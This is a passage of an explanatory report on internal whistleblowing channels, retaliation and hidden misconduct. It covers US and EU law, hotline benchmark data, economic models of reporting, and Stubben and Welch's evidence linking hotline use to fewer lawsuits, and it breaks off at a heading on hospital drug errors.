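# Internal whistleblowing channels, retaliation and hidden misconduct: the evidence and its application to AI labs

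## What internal channels do and why report counts are hard to read

Whistleblowing occurs when a member or former member of an organisation reports wrongdoing to someone who may be able to stop it. Many employers have an internal channel for these reports, such as a telephone hotline, a web form, an ombudsman or a committee of the board. Laws in the United States and the European Union forbid employers from punishing people who use these channels. The channels' records cover only what people chose to report, so they omit hidden misconduct, which is misconduct that no one able to act on it knows about. Estimates of hidden misconduct have to rely on indirect signs, chiefly how often staff use the channel and what happens to them afterwards. Finance and medicine have long had this problem, and it now also arises at companies that develop advanced AI, where outsiders can see little of the work.

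Researchers usually use the definition of whistleblowing from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). It covers disclosures of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate" practices under the employer's control, made by someone who lacks the authority to end them to somebody who has it. People whose job is to report, such as internal auditors, count too. Near and Miceli mention a US Defense Department auditor who said that his employer had transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts. Some earlier writers had applied the term only to people who go to the press or a regulator (an external report). Near and Miceli included internal reports, which stay within the organisation, because nobody had yet shown that the two work differently. Often a person reports internally, nothing happens, and the person then reports externally.

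They broke the process into four decisions. An observer decides whether the activity is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it.

Retaliation is punishment for reporting, and it can take forms other than dismissal. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), defines it as any act or omission at work that is prompted by a report and causes or may cause the reporter unjustified harm. Its examples include demotion, bad references, ostracism, blacklisting across an industry and referral to a psychiatrist.

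Speak-up culture is the shared expectation among staff that raising a concern is safe and will lead to action. Staff may trust that nobody will punish them and still expect nothing to change, and some evidence suggests that doubt about action matters more than fear of punishment. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80% named the prospect of making a difference as one of the two things most likely to make them report, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. These are self-reported motives, and people do not always know what would stop them from reporting.

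### One report, from intake to the board

Suppose a purchasing clerk at a manufacturer suspects that her manager is approving inflated invoices from a relative's company.

An employee reporting misconduct might fill in a web form without giving her name instead of ringing a hotline. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems to employers, pools their records in its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). The records for 2025 comprise 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations. About 34% came by web form, 25% by telephone and the remaining 41% by other routes, such as email or a conversation with a manager.

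The next step is triage, in which a compliance officer reads the form, judges how serious it is and sends it to someone suited to handle it, who must not be a manager accused in it. Many reports have nothing to do with fraud. Nearly half of the 2025 reports concerned workplace conduct, such as incivility or harassment, and only 2.3% concerned accounting, auditing and financial reporting. About 8% of submissions are questions rather than allegations.

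Investigators then decide what to examine, collect the invoices and interview people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors assessing a company under investigation to check whether its internal inquiries are independent, objective and properly documented. The median case took 28 days to close in 2025, up from 21 the year before.

The substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that the organisation finds wholly or partly true. NAVEX puts the median at 44%, but only 16% for reports of retaliation. An unsubstantiated report may still be true. If the clerk later receives a poor review and reports it as retaliation, the investigators have to establish why her manager wrote it, and the manager will seldom have recorded the reason.

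The company should then tell the clerk what it has done or plans to do, and why. She can receive this feedback anonymously through the web system. Finally, the compliance office informs the board or its audit committee, which oversees the accounts. The U.S. Department of Justice treats direct access to the board as one sign that a compliance office has real autonomy. It also suggests testing the process by tracking a report from start to finish. A company can have all these steps on paper and still have a channel that staff avoid, and the department's guide for prosecutors includes the question of whether the reporting mechanism has been used.

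### The legal basis

The main US statute is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a run of corporate scandals. Section 301 requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including "the confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of their concerns (quoted in Journal of Accountancy, 2010). The Act enforces this indirectly, by having the Securities and Exchange Commission direct the stock exchanges to refuse to list any company that does not comply, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher.

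Section 301 created a duty to have a channel, but Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither the Act nor the rules under it settled what a committee must do with a complaint. By 2019 the data firm Audit Analytics, in *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*, had counted 244 companies that since 2008 had disclosed a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline as a material weakness in their controls.

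Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as reproduced on the page *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, bars companies from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing an employee over a protected report. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct is fraud of certain kinds or a breach of securities rules. A report to a supervisor qualifies, so the employee need not go to the government. Someone who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and may take the case to a federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days of the complaint. A successful claimant can get the job back, with lost pay, interest and legal costs. The section covers fraud and securities law, not danger in general, and applies to companies with registered securities and their contractors and agents, so a privately held AI company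 falls largely outside it.

The European Union's directive applies more widely. It requires private employers with 50 or more workers to run an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. It also shifts the burden of proof, so that once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for justified reasons other than the report.

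### Reading the count

Boards usually see the output of all this as a number. Report volume is the number of internal reports per 100 employees per year, and the median in the NAVEX records for 2025 was 1.65. It is tempting to read such a figure as a measure of misconduct, in the way that one reads a thermometer. But a report exists only if something happened, somebody noticed, and that person then chose to speak:

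reports = incidents × chance that someone notices × chance that the witness reports

A low count can therefore come from good conduct, from wrongdoing that nobody sees, or from fear. Take two firms of the same size.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed incidents | 40 | 20 |
| Share that witnesses report | 20% | 70% |
| Reports | 8 | 14 |
| Witnessed incidents that stay hidden | 32 | 6 |

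Firm A has twice the witnessed misconduct of Firm B, little more than half the reports, and over five times as many hidden incidents. A director who compared only the report counts would worry more about Firm B, even though Firm A has more misconduct. The report count alone also can't show how much misconduct witnesses saw, because eight reports could come from 40 witnessed incidents if witnesses report a fifth of what they see, or from about 11 if they report 70%. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody saw. If staff notice only half of the incidents at each firm, the hidden totals become 72 for Firm A and 26 for Firm B.

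Changes in a firm's report count over time are no easier to interpret. Suppose Firm B sacks someone for reporting, and all the staff hear of it. Seeing or hearing of such a punishment can deter people from reporting, which is known as a chilling effect. If witnesses now report only 30% of incidents, and witnessed incidents rise to 30 because the people responsible feel safer, reports fall from 14 to 9. The compliance office could mistake this fall of more than a third for an improvement, although hidden incidents have risen from 6 to 21.

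The example assumes no duplicate or mistaken reports, whereas a real log contains duplicates, misunderstandings and complaints driven by grudges. Counting only substantiated reports doesn't fully solve this, because that count depends on the investigators as well as the facts. The 16% substantiation rate for retaliation complaints could mean that most are unfounded, that motive is hard to prove, or that companies are reluctant to find against their own managers. A low number of complaints wouldn't show that retaliation is rare either, since people who fear further retaliation may not report it.

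Hospitals are one of the few places where report counts can be compared with a separate measure of what staff have seen. Staff in English hospitals report events that harmed patients, or could have, to a national system. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) compared each hospital trust's reporting rate for 2011 with its staff's answers to a national survey. The rate had almost no relation to whether staff had seen an incident in the past month (a correlation of 0.09, which chance could easily produce). It was higher where staff said that the trust encouraged reporting (0.26) and lower where they said that it punished the people involved in incidents (−0.18). The rate had no detectable relation to mortality. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety, although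 the regulator was already examining them for that purpose.

These correlations are weak, and the encouragement staff describe explains only a small part of the differences between trusts. The incidents are also mostly mistakes, about 70% of which did no harm, and reporting a wrong dose is different from accusing an employer of fraud. Still, if the number of reports is only loosely related to the number of events for honest mistakes, there is little reason to expect a closer relationship for acts that somebody is trying to conceal.

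The chance that someone notices a problem is harder to study than the chance that they report it, because survey respondents cannot describe what they missed. *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities* (2026), a study of surgical departments, found that more experienced staff were more likely to have reported an incident in the previous year. They may be better at recognising incidents, but they may also know the procedure, feel more confident or have encountered more incidents, and the study did not measure which of these explained the difference.

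Company hotline counts are also hard to compare. In the NAVEX records, the middle 80% of organisations range from 0.3 to 13.6 reports per 100 employees, a 45-fold spread that differences in conduct alone are unlikely to explain. Part of the spread comes from record-keeping, since organisations that log reports from every route had a median of 2.36, against 1.06 for those that log only the web form and the hotline. The sample also omits organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so a firm with 200 staff appears only if it has at least 5 reports per 100 employees. During the pandemic, the median fell from about 1.40 to 1.26. NAVEX attributes this to workers' fear of drawing attention to themselves in uncertain times, which is plausible, but emptier offices would also have had fewer incidents of some kinds and fewer witnesses. A high count may even be a good sign, since the accounting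 researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found, according to Audit Analytics, that heavier hotline use is associated with fewer lawsuits.

These problems are worse where staff believe in a cause. Mission-justified misconduct is rule-breaking that the people who commit or tolerate it excuse by the importance of the organisation's cause. For example, a relief charity's field director might inflate the number of people fed so that donors keep giving. A colleague who finds out may not see this as wrongdoing, because the money does buy food. Near and Miceli observed that what looks illegitimate to a whistleblower may seem correct to the people in charge, and a shared cause gives other staff a reason to agree with those in charge. Even if the colleague does think it wrong, reporting it still feels like betraying friends and the people the charity feeds. *The Sound of Silence*, a research review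 by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, notes that people's opinion of a whistleblower depends partly on whether the person seems to act for personal gain or to benefit others, and in a charity the accused can claim to be the one helping others. Belief in the cause sometimes encourages reporting instead, since a person who joined for the cause may speak up because the misconduct endangers it. But where loyalty leads witnesses to excuse more and report less, eight reports would point to a larger hidden total than eight from a firm whose staff are there mainly for the pay.

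## Theory of when employees report and what silence reveals

A report count depends partly on the chance that a witness reports, and economists have tried to explain that chance by what the witness stands to gain and lose. In the simplest version, an employee reports if

p × B + m > q × C

Here p is the chance that a report stops the wrongdoing, and B is what stopping it would be worth to the witness. The witness also gains m from reporting, whether or not the wrongdoing stops, such as a clear conscience or a cash reward. The chance of retaliation is q, and C is the harm it would do.

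Suppose a purchasing clerk suspects her manager of approving inflated invoices. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the company will act on a report (p = 0.3) and a 40% chance that she will face retaliation. On a single arbitrary scale, she values company action at 100 and a clear conscience from reporting at 10, and she rates the harm from retaliation at 150. The expected benefit of reporting is 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 40 and the expected harm is 0.4 × 150 = 60, so she keeps quiet. If an anonymous web form halves the risk of retaliation to 0.2, the expected harm falls to 30 and she reports.

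The company could also have persuaded her to report by improving its investigations enough to raise p above 0.5, even at the original risk of retaliation. But if anonymity makes her complaint harder to investigate and p falls below 0.2 as a result, she will again stay silent.

Both sides of the rule appear in real cases. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40–80% of its cases. But everyone in the sample eventually reported, so the figures can't show which of these factors stop other people from reporting.

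A director can learn more from silence when witnesses are more likely to report. Suppose that 20 of 100 departments contain a fraud that somebody has noticed. If witnesses report 70% of the time, the director receives reports from 14 of the 20 and hears nothing from the other 6 or from the 80 clean departments. A silent department then has a 7% chance of containing a fraud (6 in 86), down from 20%. If witnesses report only 10% of the time, the chance is still 18% (18 in 98), so the director has learned almost nothing.

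### Leaving instead of reporting

Employees can also leave. In an older account, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman considered what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving things (voice), and loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at once. Hirschman assumed that exit generally requires no sacrifice unless people are loyal, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. Few people will complain where leaving is easy.

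An organization also learns less from an exit than from a complaint. The journalist Roger Lowenstein (2025) gives the example of an overcooked hamburger in *Roger Lowenstein on Albert O. Hirschman and Exit Voice and Loyalty*. If the customer complains to the waitress, the restaurant knows what went wrong, but if he just never comes back, it has to guess. Similarly, when a clerk resigns over the invoices, the personnel records may show only that she left, and the company has lost someone who might have reported the next fraud.

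The account fits employees less well than diners. Quitting a job usually costs a person income, and Hirschman acknowledged that factors other than loyalty can discourage exit. Former employees can also still go to a regulator, although Lowenstein writes that exit rules out using voice later. Loyalty could make an employee more or less likely to report. It raises B because a loyal clerk cares more about what happens to the firm, but it also raises C because she has more to lose if her colleagues shun her.

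Hirschman later wrote that his reasoning about costs was suited to "normalcy", and that the protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 had reminded him of the limits of that reasoning. Some people want to speak out whatever it achieves, and for them m may be the largest term in the rule.

### How a threat can empty a channel

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel treat the risk of retaliation as something the wrongdoer controls, rather than as the fixed number used so far. Their model has a principal who wants to stop misconduct, an agent who may commit it, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. In the clerk's case, these are head office, her manager and the clerk. The manager can't read her messages to head office, but he can see whether head office intervenes.

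Suppose head office sends auditors whenever it receives a report and never otherwise. The manager lets his staff know that he will punish someone if auditors turn up. Their arrival would prove that someone had talked and, if only the clerk handles the invoices, that it was her. She stays silent and no auditors come. The manager never has to carry out his threat, so he gives up very little by making it. Head office sees no complaints and no retaliation, exactly as it would if the manager were honest.

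There can therefore be few complaints even when there is a great deal of wrongdoing. A more responsive head office makes the problem worse, because the manager can then infer more from each intervention about who spoke. Promising anonymity may not help much, because often only a few people know of the misconduct and the manager can guess which of them reported it. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) credit this last point to Chassang and Padró i Miquel.

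Their remedy is to make interventions a less reliable sign that someone has reported, for example by sometimes intervening without a report. Suppose head office receives reports from 10 of its 100 departments and audits all 10, plus a random fifth of the other 90, which is 18 more. Only 10 of the 28 audited managers were reported by their staff. A manager who blames his staff for an audit would be right 36% of the time, whereas he would always be right if head office audited only after reports. If he punishes them anyway, he will often punish people who kept quiet, and staff who expect punishment either way have less reason to stay silent.

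If the manager's retaliation shrinks in proportion to his suspicion, the clerk's risk falls from 0.4 to about 0.14. Reporting then gives her an expected benefit of 40 and an expected loss of about 21, for a net gain of 19. She reports, because silence is worth only about 2. If she stays silent, the auditors still come one time in five, with the same chance of ending the fraud and the same risk of retaliation.

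To provide this cover, head office has to pay for audits of honest departments, and the unprompted audits must look just like the others. The audits can't all be random, because if a report changed nothing, the clerk would have no reason to report beyond her conscience.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that a principal can evaluate its policies using unverifiable reports, as long as it accounts for how those policies affect what people report. The useful evidence is the change in the number of reports after a change in how much cover reporters have. If complaints appear in a department that had reported nothing soon after unprompted audits begin, fear is a likely explanation for the earlier silence, though a real increase in misconduct or a burst of false complaints could produce the same pattern.

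### Garbled reports

A survey can provide similar cover. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called hard garbling, in which the survey system records every "yes" as "yes" but changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". A worker whose record leaks can then say that the system changed their answer. Hard garbling increased reports of harassment in a trial at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh.

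Suppose the system flips one fifth of "no" answers, and 28% of the recorded answers are "yes". To recover the true rate, subtract the share that the system flips and divide by the share that it leaves alone:

(0.28 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10

So 10% of workers meant to say "yes". Of every 100 workers, 10 answer "yes" and 90 answer "no", but the system flips 18 of the 90, so 28 are recorded as "yes". A manager who got hold of the record would know that any given "yes" had only a 36% chance (10 in 28) of being a real complaint. The employer can't tell which ones are real either, so it can learn how common harassment is but can't discipline anyone severely based on one record.

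The noise also makes the estimate less precise. If the system flips each answer independently, the number of flips among 90 "no" answers varies, and the estimate of 10% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points from the flipping alone. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this problem by fixing the number in advance, so that 2 of every 10 consecutive records would be "yes" whatever the worker said. By their formula, fixing the number across all 100 workers would cut the standard error to about 1.5 points. But fixing the number gives workers less protection if the data leak.

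An older technique, randomised response, relies on the person answering to add the noise. The worker privately rolls a die, says "yes" on a one or a two, and otherwise answers truthfully. But a frightened worker can ignore the die and say "no", and if enough do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) argues that the technique is therefore, in theory, no better than asking directly.

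Hard garbling doesn't depend on workers following instructions, but they have to believe that it works as described. Some victims will still answer "no", so if nobody invents a complaint, as Boudreau and colleagues assume, the true rate of harassment is at least the recovered 10%.

### When a report needs support

The clerk's chance of success may depend on whether anyone backs her up. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows how waiting for a second accuser can backfire, even though it seems prudent for an employer. In the paper's model, a potential offender has two opportunities to break the rules, and a different employee witnesses each. A judge convicts if the potential offender is sufficiently likely to have committed at least one offence. This standard is appealing because a person with an independent 80% chance of guilt on each of two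 charges is 96% likely to be guilty of at least one.

If the penalty is severe, however, the judge convicts only when both employees accuse. The offender can then commit just one offence, leaving the other employee with nothing to report. An employee who sees an offence infers that the colleague has probably seen none, and hesitates to report it for fear of being the only accuser and suffering for it. Accusations become unreliable evidence, and offences become common. Pei and Strulovici find that judging each accusation separately avoids this. A milder penalty can also help, because the judge may then convict on one accusation.

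Colleagues who privately believe a report may still say nothing, because giving evidence exposes their own conduct to scrutiny. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models a hospital whose managers uphold a report only if enough colleagues support it. In the model, colleagues speak only if the problem looks serious enough to outweigh the drawbacks of testifying, including the risk of having backed a report that fails. That risk weighs more heavily the more support managers require, and it weighs four times as much when they require four-fifths of colleagues as when they require half.

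Protecting the reporter's job lowers q × C for that person but leaves colleagues' risks unchanged. More people may therefore report without managers upholding a larger share of reports. The damage can also build up over time, because a new manager inherits a file that records a complaint as "unsubstantiated" but not how the previous manager reached that view, and so is less likely to believe the next one. Ercole's proposals include an amnesty for colleagues who testify, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to members of cartels. Ercole built the model to explain a pattern that NHS inquiries had already found, so its fit with those inquiries is not an independent test.

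### Calculating witnesses and known odds

These models assume that witnesses weigh what they could gain and lose, and have a fair idea of the odds. In the first example, the clerk reports only if she puts the risk of retaliation below q = 0.27, but hardly anyone could judge their manager well enough to tell a 25% risk from a 30% one. A rumour about one sacked colleague could shift her estimate by much more than that. Two firms that treat reporters equally well could therefore receive very different numbers of reports because their staff have heard different things.

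The rule is also hard to disprove because nobody can observe a witness's p, q or m directly. If the clerk reports despite poor odds, an economist can always conclude that her conscience must have been worth more than 10. It is easier to test the rule's predictions about direction, such as that a lower risk of retaliation will bring more reports.

In the 2019 working paper that preceded their article, Chassang and Zehnder found that players didn't quite follow the predicted strategies, even in a laboratory where the experimenter set the payoffs. Their departures fit a model of imperfect reasoning, and they came closer to the prediction when they could learn from others' results. Employees hear what happened to colleagues who reported, but many will face the decision only once and have few cases to learn from. Managers may not weigh the consequences carefully either, and one who retaliates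 out of anger may not care whether the auditors came because of a report or by chance.

### False reports

If reporting protects an employee from dismissal, someone about to lose their job for poor work has a reason to invent a report. Mechtenberg and colleagues model this with an employer, an employee and a prosecutor. A strong employee produces 80 points, a weak one 30 and a replacement 70, so the employer wants to dismiss weak employees and keep strong ones. An employee earns 40 points if kept on and nothing if dismissed. If any report protects the employee, weak employees report whether or not the employer has done anything wrong, while strong ones report only real misconduct.

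The false reports do harm because they make true reports less believable. With the payoffs that Mechtenberg and colleagues chose, an investigation is worthwhile only if the report has more than a two-thirds chance of being true. Suppose 40 of 100 employers break the rules and half of all employees are weak. The 40 employees who see misconduct report it, and the 30 weak employees among the other 60 report falsely. Only 57% of the 70 reports are true, so the prosecutor does better to ignore them all, and reporting no longer deters misconduct. Mechtenberg and colleagues still predicted that protection would reduce misconduct, because they assumed prosecutors would investigate every report. In their laboratory test, however, prosecutors became less responsive to reports.

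Protecting only employees whose reports prove correct can discourage honest reports, because real investigations often fail to uncover the truth. The model assumes that investigations always succeed, so in it this rule removes the motive for false reports without discouraging honest ones. If the clerk were protected only when her report succeeded, she would still face a 40% risk of retaliation in the 70% of cases where it did not. Her expected loss would be 0.7 × 60 = 42, just above the 40 that reporting is worth to her, so she would stay silent. Laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoid this problem by requiring only a reasonable belief.

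The theory shows that protection can give people a motive to lie, but not how many will act on it. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. That figure is a poor measure of lying, since an honest employee's case may be dismissed for lack of proof.

Cash rewards give employees another motive to report. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, argue that larger rewards need to go with tougher penalties for people who knowingly lie. They find that when employers can retaliate, nobody reports if the reward is below a certain minimum. If the courts' standard of proof is too strict, employees never report, and if it is too lax, they report guilty and innocent firms alike. In both cases the firm loses its reason to behave well. Making courts more accurate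 is the only change in the model that helps without such a drawback, though it costs money. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that rewards are unlikely to work where courts are unreliable. They also point out that false reports have not been a major problem for several US reward programmes, although part of the evidence comes from the agencies that run them.

Buccirossi and colleagues also argue that reward programmes should not require staff to report internally first. In their model, if senior managers are behind the fraud, an internal report warns them before any regulator hears of it, and they can offer the employee money or other benefits to take it no further. A complaint that ended in such a deal might appear in the company's records as a closed case, or not at all.

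## Hotline records and later lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the sums involved were smaller. This fits the view that a busy hotline is a sign that staff trust the channel and managers act on what they hear, rather than a sign of wrongdoing. It is much less certain whether the reports prevented the lawsuits.

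### What the records contain

The records came from NAVEX and cover 2004 to 2017. Stubben and Welch worked from coded fields, such as the type of problem, whether the reporter gave a name, how the reporter learned of the problem, how often managers opened the file and what the company concluded. They could not see the text of any report or anything that identified the people in it.

More than half of the reports (54.9%) concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 15.7% concerned business integrity (including bribery and falsified records), 11.8% concerned misuse of company assets, and 8.1% concerned safety. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the one subject for which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a channel. The accounting share fell after 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act introduced cash rewards for people who report such matters to regulators. Some accounting whistleblowers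 may have gone to regulators instead, but the share would also have fallen if other kinds of complaint had grown faster.

In a 2018 draft of the study, Stubben and Welch used three measures of how heavily a company used its system. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a white paper about the draft by the vendor, NAVEX Global, lists the number of reports per employee, the share of form fields the reporter filled in, and the number of times managers opened each file. Between 2004 and 2016, reports per 1,000 employees rose from 5.83 to 15.74 and the share of completed fields rose from 22% to 46%, while the number of times managers opened each file stayed at about 11. Misconduct is unlikely to have nearly tripled in twelve years, so most of the growth in reports probably came from greater awareness of hotlines, greater willingness to use them or better record-keeping.

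The two measures besides volume, management review and level of detail, are harder to interpret than they look. Audit Analytics notes that managers reviewed reports about accounting, retaliation or management involvement more often than personnel complaints, so a company's review figure depends partly on what its staff complain about. Welch later found that reports with less information were more likely to be substantiated, according to *The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data* (Welch and Penman, 2021), a presentation he gave with NAVEX's chief compliance officer.

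Older and more profitable companies used their reporting systems more, as did companies with fewer employees when use was measured per employee. Fast-growing companies used them less. So did companies whose rules protect managers from shareholders, for example by putting only some of the directors up for election each year, and companies with large discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can adjust to make profits look better. Use also varied widely by industry, with 5.55 reports per 1,000 employees in computing and 26.01 in utilities.

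### Fewer lawsuits and smaller fines

Stubben and Welch compared each company's use in one year with its lawsuits in the following year and over the following three. Because of this lag, a lawsuit can't itself have set off the reports that they compare it with. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, their own summary of the draft, gives these results for a rise of one standard deviation in use:

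| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Compliance officers and vendors often quote the three-year figures, but these come from a draft covering just over 900 companies. The published article covers more than 1,000. Its abstract reports the same direction of effect without percentages and links the outcomes only to report volume. The figures also changed slightly between versions; Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives one-year figures of 3.8% and 9.1%.

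"Material" excludes most ordinary disputes. According to an interview with Welch on JD Supra, a legal news site, the threshold is 5% of a company's gross margin, and the category includes enforcement actions and criminal proceedings as well as civil suits. A single employee's unfair dismissal claim would rarely be large enough to count at a big company.

Stubben and Welch took their data on fines from a database of penalties compiled by Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks corporate violations. In the April 2019 draft of their paper, 10% more reports per employee were associated with 3.1% lower fines and 1.2% lower settlements, according to the forensic accountants Fulcrum Inquiry (2019).

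### One standard deviation in reports

A standard deviation measures how far companies typically are from the average. If use follows a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above the average has heavier use than about 84% of the others. The paper's summary does not give the equivalent number of reports, but NAVEX's 2025 benchmark allows a rough estimate. The middle half of its organisations had between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees. If these volumes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which suits figures with a few very high values, a company one standard deviation above another has about four times as many reports.

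A company with 10,000 employees and the average reporting rate for 2016 would receive 157 reports a year. At a rate one standard deviation higher, it would receive about 630. That gap is a little smaller than the one between computing and utilities, and few companies could close it just by putting up posters about the hotline. If the company would otherwise have had 10 material lawsuits over three years, the draft results would predict 9.3 at the higher rate.

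This conversion is approximate because the benchmark includes private and public-sector employers outside the United States, but it fits the 2019 draft reasonably well. For the same company, a 10% increase in reports corresponds to about 16 more a year and settlements 1.2% lower. If that relationship compounds up to a fourfold increase in reports, settlements are about 16% lower, which is between the one-year and three-year figures in the table.

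The relationship may be strongest among companies whose hotlines are used least. NAVEX Global's *Hotlines & Headlines* (2019), a white paper based on further analysis by the same researchers, ranks companies by report volume and divides them into fifths. The average fine was $10.7 million in the lowest fifth and under $5 million in the fourth. More than $4.5 million of that drop came between the lowest fifth and the next one up. If the pattern holds, companies with almost no reports are the most concerning, and the difference between a moderately busy hotline and a very busy one matters less.

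However, a few very large fines could produce the same pattern, since averages are sensitive to them. The white paper also describes the gap as "savings", but its analysis adjusts only for industry and year, and the companies in the two groups may differ in many other ways. A hotline that receives almost no reports may also not work properly. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested the hotlines of nearly 250 firms and found obstacles to reporting at about a fifth of them.

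The same white paper compares report volume with press coverage. Companies in the second-lowest tenth by report volume averaged 13 negative news stories per period, compared with 7 in the second-highest tenth. The drop in negative stories as report volume rose was steepest among large companies. Press coverage is some check on the lawsuit results because journalists can write about problems that never reach court, but, like lawsuits, it can only cover problems that have come out.

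### Did the reports prevent the lawsuits?

A company with more wrongdoing should have both more reports and more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch point out that this would work against their finding, which strengthens their case against treating a high number of reports as a sign of trouble. If more wrongdoing did raise both numbers, the true benefit of reporting would be larger than they estimate.

Good management could explain why companies with more hotline reports face fewer lawsuits, even if the hotline itself has no effect. Suppose well-run companies have 20 reports per 1,000 employees and 2 lawsuits over three years, while badly run ones have 10 reports and 3 lawsuits. A researcher would find that the companies with twice as many reports had a third fewer lawsuits. But if lawsuits depend only on how managers behave, a badly run company that doubled its reports would still have 3 lawsuits.

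Stubben and Welch address this with controls, comparing companies that are alike on other measures. Welch told JD Supra that they controlled for everything they had found to predict heavier use, including governance, the age of the company and the quality of its earnings. This removes the part of good management that such measures capture. But the governance index, which was available only for a subsample of the S&P 1500, covers matters such as staggered board elections and executives' severance terms. It doesn't measure whether a plant manager listens to staff. NAVEX Global concedes, in discussing the link with profits, that well-run companies may simply encourage reporting. Following one company over time wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because a new chief executive might promote the hotline and clean up the business in the same year.

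Misconduct may also reduce reporting. Stubben and Welch acknowledge that managers may see a reporting system as a liability, since a court can demand its records. Their *Harvard Business Review* article (2018) cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said that their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. Suppose a finance director falsifies the accounts in 2012 and discourages staff from using the hotline, and investors sue in 2014. The data will show few reports followed by a lawsuit, but the fraud caused both. Measuring hotline use before the lawsuit doesn't rule this out, because the director knew of the fraud two years before the investors did. If misconduct does reduce reporting in this way, the evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits is weaker, but a lack of reports is a more useful warning because it results from the hidden misconduct.

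Early settlements also complicate the link between reports and lawsuits, because a company that hears of harassment through its hotline can pay the victim to leave quietly before anyone sues. It would then have one more report and one fewer lawsuit, even though the harasser kept his job. Buccirossi and colleagues feared similar private deals when senior managers are the first to hear of a fraud.

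Stubben and Welch found that heavier internal use did not go with more external reports. An increase might be expected if companies were ignoring complaints and driving staff to regulators. Heavier use also went with lower fines, which a company can't cancel by settling with an employee. Neither result rules out concealment, because people who accept money for their silence don't usually go to a regulator, and a regulator can't fine a company for something it never hears about. NAVEX Global found that the total amount of fines kept falling at higher report volumes even where the number of fines did not. NAVEX Global suggests that companies with more reports may admit misconduct earlier, or that regulators may give them credit for having a good system. Either could lead to a smaller fine for the same offence.

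The data came from NAVEX, a hotline vendor with an obvious interest in the result. Every company in the study had bought a NAVEX system, so the results compare heavier with lighter users and can't show what happens when a company has no such system. NAVEX Global's press release *Independent Ground-Breaking Research Shows Strong Return on Investment for Whistleblower Hotline Use* (2018) says that the researchers approached the company unprompted and that neither they nor George Washington University received any payment for the work. Fox's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Reporting System* reports that NAVEX later sponsored a series of interviews with Welch. There is no sign that NAVEX influenced the analysis, but its publicity claimed more than the research showed. The press release claims that companies that used their internal systems heavily had fewer external reports, whereas the researchers'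 summaries from the same month say only that they found no increase in them. The white paper tells compliance officers that more reporting is "always better", but three years later Welch still listed as an open question whether the useful number of reports has an upper limit.

Finally, lawsuits and fines reflect only misconduct that somebody discovered and pursued. Some lawsuits have no merit, and others arise from how a company treats an employee who reports misconduct internally. In 2016, for example, two employees of MiMedx, a US medical company, told its officers about improper accounting for sales. Audit Analytics recounts that the company denied the allegations and sued the employees, who then sued over retaliation. An internal investigation later confirmed the misconduct.

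The results are therefore strong evidence against the belief, which Stubben and Welch heard from many executive teams, that zero reports is a sensible goal. They don't show that a company can reduce its lawsuits by generating more reports. They are also of little help in judging a single company by its report count, because even the difference between 157 and 630 reports is associated with a difference of less than one lawsuit in ten.

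### Drug errors in eight hospital units

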